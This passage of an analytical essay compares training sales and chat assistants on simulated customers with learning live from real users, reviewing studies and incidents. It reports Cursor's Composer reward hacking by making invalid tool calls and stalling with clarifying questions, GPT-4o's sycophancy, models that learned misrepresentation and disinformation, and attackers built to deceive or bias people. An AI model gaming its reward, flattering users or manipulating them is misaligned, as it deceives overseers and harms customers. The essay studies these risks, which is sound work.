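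This last point also counts against the argument, because a frozen policy can't adapt when real customers recognize its tricks, which may then stop working. And live learning doesn't always produce a warning, since an assistant that gets slightly pushier with each update may never behave badly enough on any one day for anyone to remark on it.

### The argument against modelling people

A more general objection comes from research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about building AGI systems around models of human preferences or behaviour. Kumar was then at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Two of their arguments apply to a shop assistant.

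The paper's first argument is about audits. Its example is an AI system that designs a city's public transport, with people checking the design before it is built. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design, because the system could not have learned to make a design look good without making it good. If the system does model people, it may have learned what they approve of, so passing the check is weaker evidence. The paper compares this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, and whose result shows only that he can pass tests.

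In the shop, the equivalent of the transport design is a conversation, and an employee reads it to check whether the customer was treated fairly. Suppose the developers trained the assistant on synthetic customers and rewarded it when those customers sounded satisfied. The assistant has then had a great deal of practice producing conversations in which the customer seems content, and that is what the employee sees in the transcript. If the company also tests the assistant on the same synthetic customers, the test is even less independent.

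Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the problem doesn't disappear without human models. If developers keep rejecting flawed versions and trying again, they will eventually get one that passes their checks, possibly because its flaws are well hidden. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when someone rejects a version, whereas a human model used in training applies it constantly.

They also argue that developers could build a manipulative system by mistake, since developers rarely build exactly what they intended. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a small change can turn a system that understands people into one that manipulates them. Dezfouli and colleagues' trust task, which appeared a year later, illustrates this. A programmer could turn the fair partner into the swindler by changing the reward formula and training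 again. The same change could happen by accident, for example if a company meant to reward customer satisfaction as well as sales, but a bug left only the sales bonus.

The essay also raises more speculative worries, including that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Its authors say their arguments aren't meant to be decisive, and they list reasons why avoiding human models is hard. A system needs some knowledge of people to be useful to them, and even a technical task like designing a bus network contains clues about the people who will ride the buses. The makers of a chat assistant can't follow the advice literally, because training it on human writing is enough to give it a considerable model of people.

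Live learning also produces human models. An assistant that has learned from a million customers which pitches work has absorbed a model of those customers, though nobody set out to build one. But that knowledge is mixed up with everything else in a policy the shop trained for one purpose, whereas a synthetic user is a separate program. The company can reuse it with a new reward or sell it, and anyone who steals it can train a policy against the shop's customers without ever talking to one. The argument against human models therefore applies only weakly to chat assistants in general, and more strongly to detailed simulators of particular populations.

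### Simulated people for sale

By 2026, companies no longer needed to build such simulators themselves. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) lists several firms that provide them. Aaru, Simile and Expected Parrot simulate how people would respond to prices, products and marketing messages. Outset and Listen Labs use interviews to build "digital twins", or models of specific individuals.

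Simile's founders include Joon Sung Park, who led the creation of Smallville, a virtual town of AI characters, in 2023. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI*, a post by one of Simile's investors, reports more than $200 million in new funding at a $2 billion valuation. Daily Research News Online's *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026) quotes the company's mission as "to simulate all eight billion people on earth, accurately and honestly". Simile justifies this much as academic defenders of simulation do. Its *The Simulation Company* opens with "Pilots don't train with real passengers" and argues that the most consequential decisions reach the public untested.

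Simile's *Announcing our $100M Series A* advertises this kind of search, inviting customers to change one assumption or one person in the simulated society and watch what happens. Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99%, but The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) notes that these are the company's own figures and that the premise is contested.

Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, reports that Aaru simulated nearly 2 million voters in New York's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Aaru builds its agents from data such as credit card purchases and food-delivery orders. One of its founders, Ned Koh, described a survey by the consultancy EY in which 82% of people said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Aaru's simulation gave about 40%, and Koh says the true figure is 20 to 30%.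 If that is right, a simulator fitted to behaviour can sometimes predict people better than they predict themselves, which is useful to anyone who wants to influence what they do. But this is a single example, chosen by someone who was selling the product.

Artificial Societies, another start-up, says in its launch text on the investment firm Y Combinator's site that it has built 2.5 million personas. By the company's count, they have given large companies over 18 million responses, some on advertising and crisis communications. That is about a fifth of the 83 million conversations in the hypothetical test of 10,000 wordings, but the responses come from work for several clients, not from one search.

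*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive. Each is a list of attributes, such as age, English proficiency and tolerance for risk, and becomes an agent only when somebody pairs it with a language model. The researchers released about a million of these personas and ran 18,189 trials. In a separate check, the agents correctly showed or suppressed an assigned trait in 91.5% of 400 trials. An agent told to be impatient therefore usually acts impatient, but it may not act like a real impatient person.

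Most of the uses these companies advertise are tests of something a person has already written or designed, and they involve a much smaller search than training a policy. Turning such a test into training takes little more than feeding the score back to the program that writes the messages. ByteDance already trains its telephone sales agent this way, on its own simulated customers.

### Are laboratory games too simple?

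Picking one of two squares for a cent per smiley face is very different from talking to a sales assistant. The players chose between two options or among five levels of investment, and a network with ten cells or fewer could predict their choices well enough. In a conversation, the assistant and the customer can say anything. The customer has also met salespeople before, and she can close the chat window. We therefore can't use the 76% that carried over in the choice task to estimate how much of a sales pitch for a kettle would carry over.

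But the games' simplicity also limited the adversary. It couldn't speak, flatter, invent a deadline or ask about a dead husband. In the choice task it controlled only when a fixed number of wins would come up, yet it moved people's choices by 20 points. A chat assistant has far more ways to influence people, so the effects in conversation could be larger as well as smaller, depending mostly on how good the simulator is.

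How much of an effect carries over from a simulator to people depends heavily on the simulator's quality. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports experiments with pictures that researchers had altered slightly to make neural networks misclassify them. In one comparison, where chance was 50%, a network gave the intended wrong answer 85.3% of the time and people gave it 52% of the time, so only about 6% of the network's above-chance effect carried over. A likely reason for the contrast with Dezfouli and colleagues' results is that they fitted their model to people's choices, including mistakes, while image classifiers learn to label pictures correctly.

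Today's simulated customers may be poor models of individuals. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* says little is known about how well digital twins predict reactions to new advertisements. Aaru itself told Roytburg that it couldn't predict the behaviour of Donald Trump or Jerome Powell, even with decades of their public statements.

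A shop doesn't have to predict individuals, though. To raise the share of customers who buy from 5% to 6%, it needs a wording that persuades any one more customer in a hundred. Shopify's simulator correctly predicted whether shoppers would add items to their carts more or less often in 77% of its comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. That is too unreliable for a final decision but quite useful for choosing which wordings to test. If a shop ran 10,000 wordings through a simulator and tried only the best 100 on customers, the live test would need 830,000 people instead of 83 million. Many large retailers have 830,000 customers.

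A bank has already done something like this. Market Business News' *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* describes two field experiments with about 330,000 customers, in which the bank used digital twins to help choose how to present its offers. Take-up of a credit card offer was 6% higher than with the bank's usual messages, and agreement to a payroll transfer was 25% higher, both in relative terms. But customers in the new group also received more varied messages, so the experiments don't show how much the twins contributed. The credit card result was only marginally significant, and the consultancy whose employees wrote most of the paper also funded it.

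Dezfouli and colleagues themselves point out a more technical weakness. They fitted their model to people whom nobody was trying to steer, but the adversary then pushed it into situations those people had never been in, where its predictions may be poor. The researchers kept their networks small partly for this reason. The problem weakens the most frightening part of the search argument, because a simulator has the least data on strategies that no salesperson has ever tried.

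They also describe a remedy, which is to try the strategy on people, retrain the model on their reactions, and search again. They conjecture that this process will often converge on the behaviour the experimenter wants. A company that worked this way would test unfinished versions on some real people, so it would lose part of simulation's appeal to both its defenders and its users. It wouldn't need many people. If each round took as many as the test of the choice task, ten rounds would take 1,570.

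## The case for learning from real users in small, supervised steps

Supporters of live learning would go further than Dezfouli and colleagues' remedy. They would argue that if a company needs real people to correct its simulator, it might as well learn from them directly, in updates small enough for users and staff to object before much has changed.

### What a simulator leaves out

A synthetic customer's reaction to a sales pitch is only a prediction, but training rewards the policy as if the reaction were real. Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the reward, so the policy tends to learn behaviour that scores well because the prediction is wrong. The finished product then uses that behaviour on real customers.

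Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, give an example similar to the kettle shop. A language model plays someone buying a first espresso machine, who wants it to last and to be easy to clean. It accepts any reasonable machine that the assistant describes as well reviewed. A real buyer imagines cleaning the machine every week, worries about spare parts and looks at several alternatives. Training on the simulated buyer doesn't reward the assistant for asking about these concerns. Similarly, a tutor trained on a simulated student who understands every explanation at once doesn't learn how to explain.

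Lin and Tomlin build user simulators themselves and want better ones, so they aren't arguing for live learning. But their example shows what it has to offer. Hesitating, comparing and walking away are how a customer uses her own judgment, and a policy that has met only agreeable programs has never had to deal with them. Real customers make it deal with them from the first day. (It may learn to wear down their hesitation instead of answering it, which depends on the reward.)

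A separate argument for small steps is that if today's assistant differs only slightly from yesterday's, a bad change does limited damage, and the staff know roughly which update caused it.

### One live cycle at Cursor

The best-documented case comes from Cursor's tools for programmers. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on users' reactions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

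In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The kettle shop's reward has no penalty for a failed pitch, so its assistant loses nothing by pestering a customer who is unlikely to buy.

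The training method uses actions taken by the current policy to calculate how to change it. After an update, the existing data come from the previous policy, so Cursor has to release the new version to get fresh data. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

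1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users.
2. Its software records how they respond, and the company turns billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) into rewards.
3. Training updates the model on those rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of test tasks to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

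A full cycle would also compare the new model with a control group of randomly chosen users who keep the old one. Cursor reports such a comparison for Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error, and they don't claim that every version goes through such a test. With a new version every five hours, a week-long comparison would span more than thirty versions.

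The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and people used the tool as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions as they used to (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). So live learning made Tab less intrusive, in effect by removing suggestions that users would have rejected.

Cursor also trains its models in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues think this has worked very well. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but they find it much harder to simulate the person directing the work, and write that simulating users "unavoidably introduces modeling error". Training on real users removes that source of error.

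Few companies have the traffic to work this way. A shop with a million customers a year sees about 570 in five hours and makes perhaps 29 sales. It would need six days, according to the sample-size formula, just to compare two wordings. Its steps would therefore be slow, and they couldn't be very small if it wanted to see any effect.

### How Composer cheated

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In one case, the problem involved Composer's calls to tools, which it uses for tasks such as reading a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

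Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell steeply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since it can target any part of the system that collects and scores reactions. But they argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, so each attempt becomes, in effect, a bug report. "In simulated RL, a model that cheats simply posts a higher score," they write, whereas people with work to finish will notice that it isn't getting done.

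The evidence for this is mixed. Cursor says its monitoring caught the excessive clarifying questions, which suggests that staff watching a chart mattered at least as much as angry users. Companies can monitor simulated training too. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as much synthetic data as its predecessor and warned that this had led to more reward hacking. It used automated monitoring tools to find the problems.

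The bug-report argument also assumes that victims can tell when something has gone wrong. A programmer notices when an edit never arrives, but a customer who bought a kettle because she believed a false deadline doesn't know she has anything to complain about. Live learning is therefore good at exposing failures that annoy people, but much worse at exposing successful manipulation.

### Learning from what people write back

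A purchase or a click carries very little information, and two recent methods try to learn from users' words instead. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. The researchers had a language model sort users' messages to ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. About 26.5% were renewed attempts at a request with some feedback, such as a correction, and 1.25% were praise. Users therefore gave this kind of feedback about twenty times as often as praise, and they often explained what was wrong.

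The researchers used these conversations in two ways. In the first, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's next message, and the researchers train it to prefer the rewrite. In the second, a model summarizes a user's past conversations as a "persona". It then generates 64 answers to a request, and a second model picks the best and worst for someone with that persona. When ten people judged the results, the trained models beat the original one in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

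None of this involved live traffic. The researchers kept the users' stored messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from a Llama model, so a user may be complaining about an answer that is no longer there. For mathematical reasoning, they found no public record of real conversations, so they used simulated users. They expect major gains from learning from live users but haven't tested it.

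Users' feedback also needed heavy filtering. The rewriting method improved the score on real users' requests by 23.4 points with quality filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. The unfiltered data included harmful feedback and complaints that contradicted the user's earlier requests, so some filtering is sensible. But filtering also lets the company decide which objections its model learns from.

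Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* that companies waste the experience their models gain after release. Their method needs no numerical reward. The model reads transcripts of its own attempts and writes notes on what it has learned. Training then teaches it to behave without the notes as it would with them, and the company releases the improved model to collect more transcripts.

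The Microsoft researchers tested this on two text games, not on live traffic or stored conversations, and didn't tell the model the rules. In Frozen Lake, the model has to cross a small grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban, it has to push a box to a target. One small model's success rate at Frozen Lake rose from 7.3% to 31.1% in the first round, and another's at Sokoban rose from 7.5% to 21.4%. These results show that a model can learn from written feedback, but the games involved no people whose interests it could harm.

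The notes could be useful for supervision, though, because they are in ordinary English. If a shop used this method, an employee could find a note saying that customers who mention a bereavement respond well to talk of companionship, and delete it before training. Dong and colleagues' loop has no such check, but one would be easy to add.

### Where users' reactions are a poor guide

A programmer accepting an edit is a good sign that it helped her. She asked for it, she can run the code, and she will probably remove it if it breaks something. Cursor usually has her reaction within an hour. An edit with a security flaw may stay in place for years, but the company mostly rewards the model for edits that serve her interests.

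Reactions in a chat are less reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant to earn heart emojis, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The training combined predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 280 extra per million messages, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

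Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. That problem was easy to spot. The researchers also found that the model's tone became more cheerful, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is much harder to tell whether a more cheerful companion is better for people who come to it with relationship troubles, and hearts don't measure that.

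Meta has also used small, supervised steps to train AI companions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. The main reward came from paid annotators' preferences, and Meta also used signals from real users, including whether they wrote again within ten minutes. Each new version had to pass safety checks. Meta then usually tested it on about 10% of traffic for a week, against a control group of the same size.

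Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, based on how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, the amount of use among people who used them at all. The exception was version 12, whose depth fell by 2.9%. The staff concluded that they had optimized too heavily for their model of users' preferences and set a limit for later versions.

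The engineering was careful, and the supervision worked as intended. But a control group can reveal harm only if someone measures it, and this supervision was set up to catch versions that people used less. A version that kept lonely users talking until three in the morning would have counted as a success in the weekly comparison, and only the safety checks could have stopped it.

Sales assistants fall somewhere between coding assistants and companions. A purchase costs the customer money, so it is better evidence of what she wants than another ten minutes of chat. She can also return the product, but she may do so weeks later, after the model has been updated many more times. Politics is probably the worst case. A campaign's assistant could learn from donations or promises to vote, and a voter can't test its claims the way a programmer can test code by running it.

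### Adapting to one person

Composer's loop updates one model for many users, so a single programmer's habits barely affect it. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions tailored to particular organizations, and Jin and colleagues' personas are tailored to individual users. In Jin and colleagues' harmless example, the model learns to include statistics in its answers because a user likes them.

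If an assistant were rewarded for sales, the most valuable fact in a customer's persona might be that she buys late at night, after mentioning her son. An assistant that talked to her for months could collect many such facts and learn from its successes. Changing the assistant in small steps would hardly protect her, because each change would be slight and she would have no other version to compare it with. The company's control groups measure averages over thousands of people, so they could miss the effect on her.

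Live learning isn't strictly necessary for this. Jin and colleagues' method can update a persona while the model stays the same, so a frozen policy with a good memory could also adapt to her. But live learning adds the chance to discover, from real sales, which facts about people are worth exploiting.

It also requires a company to keep detailed records of its users, and companies can be sold. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had finished acquiring it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a worry that arose in the weeks around the takeover, though an investigation doesn't show that any confidential data reached SpaceX. Users who agree to let one company learn from them can't know who will own the records later.

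### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

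The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the user ratings had probably increased sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

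OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of real users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

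The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company could see the problem by Sunday, after two days of monitoring. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

Supporters of live learning can point out that offline tests missed the model's flattery and real use exposed it within days. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes that its tests don't cover. A company that had trained its model on synthetic users and then stopped watching might have left the flattery in place for months.

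Critics can cite the same facts. Users' approval helped cause the problem, and the trial on real users, which should have caught it, favoured the release. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

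The episode is weak evidence about learning in small steps, because GPT-4o didn't learn from users' ratings between updates. OpenAI collected feedback, trained a new version in a batch and released it as a major update, one of only a handful in the year after GPT-4o's launch.

Smaller steps might even have hidden the problem. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies flatter the user, and an update every five hours multiplies that share by 1.01, bringing it to 10.1% after the first update. By the sample-size formula, detecting that change would take about 1.4 million replies from each version. After a week the share would be about 14%, and roughly a thousand replies from each version would be enough to distinguish the new model from the week-old one. A company that learns in small steps therefore needs to compare each version with a much older one as well as with its predecessor. It also needs a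 measure of flattery, which OpenAI's launch tests didn't include.

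## Do strategies learned on synthetic users work on real people?

If most strategies found on synthetic users fail on real customers, searching for such strategies at large scale is much less worrying. The case for training on synthetic users is also weaker, because honesty learned in a simulator might carry over to real people just as poorly.

In Dezfouli and colleagues' choice task, about three-quarters of the effect carried over to people. Studies that more closely resemble a sales conversation have had mixed results.

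### Better and worse synthetic users

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of synthetic user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant and changed only the program that played the user. One copy trained with a role-playing language model, and another with their grounded simulator, built from the same model and the WildChat conversations.

The researchers then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. Each person saw two unnamed assistants' responses side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time.

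| Synthetic user in training | Score with that synthetic user, before and after training (out of 100) | Share of people's choices won against the untrained assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-playing model | 68.5 → 88.5 | 50.6% (95% interval 46.5 to 54.9) |
| Grounded simulator | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% (95% interval 54.3 to 61.8) |

Both assistants gained 20 points or slightly more in simulation, but only the one trained on the grounded simulator did detectably better with people. When the two trained assistants competed directly, people preferred that one 57.3% of the time. A developer who looked only at the training scores would not have known that the other assistant had not detectably improved with people.

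Testing an assistant on a different simulator from the one it was trained on helps, but not enough. With the grounded simulator as the user, the assistant trained on the role-player still scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people didn't notice the improvement. This suggests that even a grounded simulator can overstate how much an assistant has improved, although scores and preferences are different measures and the people did only writing tasks.

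Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator. Giving it real people's opening messages, then personas, produced better assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests on which other language models judge the answers, but neither change produced results as good as the grounded simulator's. Switching to a newer role-playing model more than twice the size made no significant difference, presumably because a more capable model writes more fluently without behaving more like a customer. Roughly doubling the size of the grounded simulator did help, raising the resulting assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68.4% to 75.0%. A company with plenty of customer records and computing power can therefore expect its simulators to keep improving.

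The grounded simulator's advantage was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and not significant in mathematics and coding, where answers are mostly right or wrong regardless of who asks. Like creative writing, a sales conversation has no correct answer, so the choice of simulator probably matters a good deal there.

But this study rewarded helpfulness. People wanted a good blog post, and training made the assistant better at writing one. A manipulative assistant has to steer people toward something they didn't ask for, and they may resist. A simulator fitted to conversations where people ask ChatGPT for help is based on very little data about how they behave when somebody is trying to sell them something. So we can't assume that influence would transfer to real people as well as helpfulness did.

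### Sales pitches trained on role-played buyers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives a reason to think that companies could learn to influence people without human data. The Stanford researchers trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. The audience was GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, playing 20 personas. Nobody had fitted these personas to customers' behaviour. The two examples printed in the paper are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

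For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and every persona picked one and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the pitch that most personas preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the personas' explanations. El and Zou instructed the model throughout to stay true to the product description, biography or article. A training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so almost anyone could run this sort of search.

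The gains were modest. In head-to-head contests judged by the personas, where 50% is a tie, text feedback brought these win rates against the untrained model:

- sales pitches: 50.5% for Qwen and 55.9% for Llama
- campaign speeches: 53.0% and 54.9%
- social media posts: 57.5% and 52.4%

To find out what the models had picked up along the way, El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, check the messages for problems. These are the shares of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets:

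| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |

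The relative changes sound far more alarming than most of the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's posts did get much worse, rising from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, but misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose only from about 23 in 1,024 to 27. El and Zou ran each check three times, and in two of the runs on Llama's pitches GPT-4o flagged the same number before and after training, so that whole increase comes from the third.

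The disinformation check is also crude. It looks for figures that aren't in the source, so it misses false claims without numbers and flags true figures from elsewhere. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of the training. The version that gained Llama 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The word "sales" also overstates the result, because each persona had to buy one of the two products, whereas a real customer can buy neither.

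El and Zou repeated all their experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. So there is reasonably good evidence that competing for an audience increases misrepresentation and populism in these models, but the evidence for the other harms is weak.

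The researchers then showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). It had won 55.9% of comparisons in simulation, so the whole effect appears to have transferred.

The 925 choices came from 38 people and only 49 pairs of descriptions, but the published significance test treats every choice as independent. They can't be fully independent, because if one description is better, most people who see that pair will pick it. If answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error roughly doubles and 56.2% is no longer significantly above 50%. I still think some transfer is likely, but the close match between 55.9% and 56.2% is not reliable evidence for it.

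The test also doesn't show that deception transferred. At the rates in the table, 49 descriptions from either the trained or the untrained model would contain about one misrepresentation. People must have preferred the trained model's descriptions for other reasons, such as livelier writing. In El and Zou's example of a misrepresentation, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product listing didn't mention silicone. That detail may well help sell the case, but to find out, the researchers would have had to show people the same pitch with and without it.

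Suh and colleagues' assistant learned nothing that people valued from training with a role-played user, yet a role-played Dorothy apparently helped Llama learn to write better advertisements. The most likely explanation is that El and Zou's task was much shorter. Their model wrote one paragraph, and a language model trained on a lot of advertising can probably predict fairly well which of two paragraphs people will like. Suh and colleagues' assistant had to keep up a conversation, and when the grounded simulator played the user, the gap between assistants trained on realistic and role-played users widened as conversations went on. A crude simulator may therefore be good enough for training a model to write slogans, but training it for a ten-minute sales conversation needs a realistic one.

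### Attackers fitted to human data

Writing an advertisement that people like isn't an attack on them, but two other studies used models of people to push real participants towards decisions that were designed to be bad.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied people who make decisions with an AI's advice. In one task, a participant reads a profile and guesses whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The AI offers its own guess and explains it with scores showing how much age, occupation and other features counted for or against that guess. The Purdue University researchers collected decisions from 272 people across four such tasks and trained a small neural network to predict them. The network predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

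They then searched for explanations that would produce the decision they wanted. In simplified form, they looked for the altered explanation $e'$ that makes the following as small as possible:

$$L\big(H(x, y_m, e'),\ \hat{y}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = y_m$$

$H$ is the network's prediction of what a person will decide, given the case $x$, the AI's recommendation $y_m$ and the explanation. The target decision is $\hat{y}$, and $L$ is large when the prediction and the target disagree. The condition after "subject to" makes the scores add up to the same side as the recommendation. The researchers didn't change the recommendation itself, so participants saw the AI's usual advice with a manipulated explanation.

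In the harmful version, the researchers tried to make people's decisions more biased, for example by getting them to guess that men earned more than $50,000 and women less, or that black defendants would reoffend and white ones wouldn't. New participants who saw the doctored explanations made significantly more biased decisions in three of the four tasks, though in each case on only one of two measures of bias. The evidence was weaker in the fourth task, spotting toxic comments.

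In the helpful version, the target was the answer that best combined human and AI judgment, and the same network produced explanations that made people more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was again toxic comments, where people were already right over 80% of the time. People generally rated the doctored explanations, harmful or helpful, as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones.

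That last result is the worrying one for autonomy. Someone who asks for reasons is trying to use her own judgment, and Li and Yin's method gives her reasons chosen for their effect on her. However, Li and Yin targeted yes-or-no decisions by paid volunteers who had little at stake, and people might read the reasons more carefully if the money were theirs.

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) compared an attacker that relied on a psychological theory with one that relied on a neural network. Seventy-five students in teams of three played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how much they trusted each one. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For ten rounds the assistant answered correctly 75% of the time. For the other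 fifteen, without the players' knowledge, it tried to lower the team's score.

An assistant that lies every time soon loses everyone's trust, so the attacker has to ration its lies. It needs a model of how trust changes. In the theory-based model, expected trust depends on how often the assistant has been right and wrong so far:

$$\text{expected trust} = \frac{1 + w_s n_s}{2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f}$$

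Here $n_s$ and $n_f$ count its successes and failures, and $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how strongly people react to each. With both weights at 1, an assistant that has been right seven times and wrong three gets 8/12, or 0.67. The model then scales the results so that each player's trust across the team adds up to 1. The other attacker replaced the formula with a neural network trained on how players had actually divided their points. Both attackers lied by agreeing with the best player so far whenever that player was wrong.

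The neural-network attacker significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams (p < 0.01). The drop for the 12 teams facing the theory-based attacker could have been chance (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05). These results fit the idea that realistic models of people make stronger attackers, but they don't isolate the effect of realism, because the two attackers also had different rewards and planned different numbers of rounds ahead. The theory-based model also relied on data, since the researchers estimated its weights from the first ten rounds.

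The teams did learn to distrust the assistant, but only after losing points. Musaffar and colleagues believe their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, because it needs prompt and accurate information about who was right. They also suspect that people without such feedback would be slower to distrust the assistant. Both points could apply to an assistant that sells kettles, which rarely gets feedback on whether its advice was good. The customer may never find out either.

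### Realism helps honest and dishonest developers alike

Grounding a simulator in human data improved transfer to real people for Suh and colleagues, who wanted helpful assistants, and probably for Musaffar and colleagues, who wanted a saboteur. Li and Yin got both helpful and harmful results from one network. Similarly, Dezfouli and colleagues trained both a fair partner and a swindler on one model of investors. There seems to be no way to make a simulator realistic enough to train helpful systems but not harmful ones.

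Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to deceive simulated house buyers less. If simulated buyers don't believe and doubt the same things as real ones, some of that improvement may not carry over to real buyers. Developers who care about safety could address this by making simulated buyers more realistic, but that would also make them more useful for training a model to manipulate real people.

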